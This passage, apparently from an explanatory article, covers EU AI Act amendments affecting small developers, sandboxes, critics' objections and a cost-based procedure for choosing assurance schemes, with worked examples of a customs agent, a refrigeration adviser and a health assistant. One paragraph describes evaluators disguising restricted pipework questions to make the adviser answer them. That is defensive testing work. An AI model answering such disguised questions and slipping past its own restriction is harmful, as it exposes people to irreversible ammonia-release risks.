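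The amendments strengthen the new provider's position by requiring the original provider to supply enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a developer should look for such a clause before building.

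The Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools. This includes suppliers of general models released under free licences, although a large company seems unlikely to negotiate individually with each small firm that downloads its weights.

In an EU **regulatory sandbox**, a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time before release. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may also open one for the whole EU, with priority for smaller firms. But that sandbox would cover only systems built on a general model made by the same developer or its parent group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A small firm that builds on another company's model would have to use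 a national sandbox.

### What small firms and critics object to

ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, welcomes the later dates and simpler documents but argues that a delay doesn't make compliance cheaper. It puts the cost for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. Estimates that high generally include setting up a quality management system. ACT also wants more practical templates and warns that there may be too few assessment bodies. It notes that it is still unclear how easily small firms will get into the EU-level sandbox, though most would not qualify.

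The schedule supports ACT's complaint about practical help. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The customs agent's side-by-side trial alone would take all three months.

Other critics think the EU has weakened its rules too much. In November 2025, more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions called the wider package of digital reforms that the Commission was preparing a historic rollback of digital rights. The final AI law weakens the rules less than the Commission proposed in some respects. For example, the Commission wanted to end registration for systems that are on the Annex III list but that their developers have judged not to be high-risk, whereas the law only shortens the registration form.

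The critics have a stronger case on systems already in use. If a developer sells the first unit before the high-risk duties begin, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives developers a reason to release a system before December 2027 and then avoid improving it. Small developers need guidance on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change, because their suppliers replace models often.

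### A decision procedure

A developer can choose a scheme by working through severity, exposure and reversibility.

1. List the harmful failures and the worst realistic result of each.
2. Estimate how many uses a year could produce each failure, and who would be harmed.
3. Ask whether somebody would notice the failure in time and could undo it.
4. Use ordinary software to block failures that are both severe and irreversible.
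5. Find the worst failure that remains in the table below, and check whether the law requires more.
6. Compare the cost of testing each function with what the function is worth. If testing costs more, leave the function out.

| Worst remaining failure | Minimum scheme |
|---|---|
| Costs the owner money, and somebody can undo it | Baseline precautions, the owner's tests and a short assurance case |
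| Costs the owner money, and nobody can undo it | The same, with a cap on losses or human approval |
| Costs customers or the public money | A declaration with published test results, and liability insurance |
| Could injure trained workers who can check the answer | An outside evaluation in a fixed number of days, and liability insurance |
| Could injure people who can't check the answer | An outside evaluation, liability insurance and an independent committee that can switch the system off |

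Exposure then determines how many tests the chosen scheme needs, through the limits on individual risk and total harm.

**The customs agent** needs the least outside checking because its mistakes mostly cost the freight firm money, and clerks approve expensive shipments before filing. The firm can rely on its own tests, caps and a short assurance case. An outside assessment at BSI's prices would cost more than the agent saves in its first year.

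Clerks take 20 minutes to prepare a declaration, so 3,000 a year cost $50,000. With the agent, the firm would pay $13,500 for the test plan, $6,300 for monitoring, $10,000 for clerks' work on the more valuable shipments and about $6,000 in model fees. The total is $35,800, which would save the firm $14,200 before the cost of building the agent. If testing and monitoring cost the same for a smaller firm, one that files fewer than about 1,750 declarations a year would lose money in the first year. Such a firm should not deploy the agent unless it expects to keep the same model for longer.

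**The refrigeration adviser** can contribute to a death, and an ammonia release can't be undone. Technicians can check some of its answers, but neighbours at risk from a release can't. Answering 600 pipework questions a year saves technicians at most $5,000, if each answer saves ten minutes, while the 1,800 expert-graded tests for those questions cost $9,000. Unless the tests stay valid for two years, the developer should have the system respond to pipework questions with pages from the approved manual rather than in the model's own words.

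Answering the other 11,400 questions saves the dairies up to $95,000 a year and requires only 360 expert-graded tests. A ten-day outside evaluation would cost $12,000, or $200 per dairy. The evaluator should spend much of that time disguising questions about pipework to try to get the adviser to answer them. If disguised questions still get pipework advice after repairs, the developer should not release the adviser at all.

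**The health assistant** has the weakest case for free-form treatment advice. A wrong dose can kill, a parent may give it within minutes, and many users can't check the answer. Even if the 240 answers clinicians graded were a random sample and none were harmful, the true rate could still be 1.25%, or 625 harmful conversations a year. The developer should therefore leave doses to approved leaflets and nurses, which might also keep the assistant from counting as a medical device.

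The tests and the nurses cost about $27,000 a year, or $5.34 per user. A health ministry could reasonably pay for these and the outside evaluation, and appoint the committee. If no nurse is available, or nobody who reads the language can work with a clinician, the developer should offer only a search of approved leaflets.

The developer should also check that the assistant is safer than the general chatbot people would otherwise use, by giving both the same prompts. Having clinicians grade 240 of the chatbot's answers would cost about $3,000, or 60 cents per user. If the assistant gives as many harmful answers as the chatbot, the developer should not release it.
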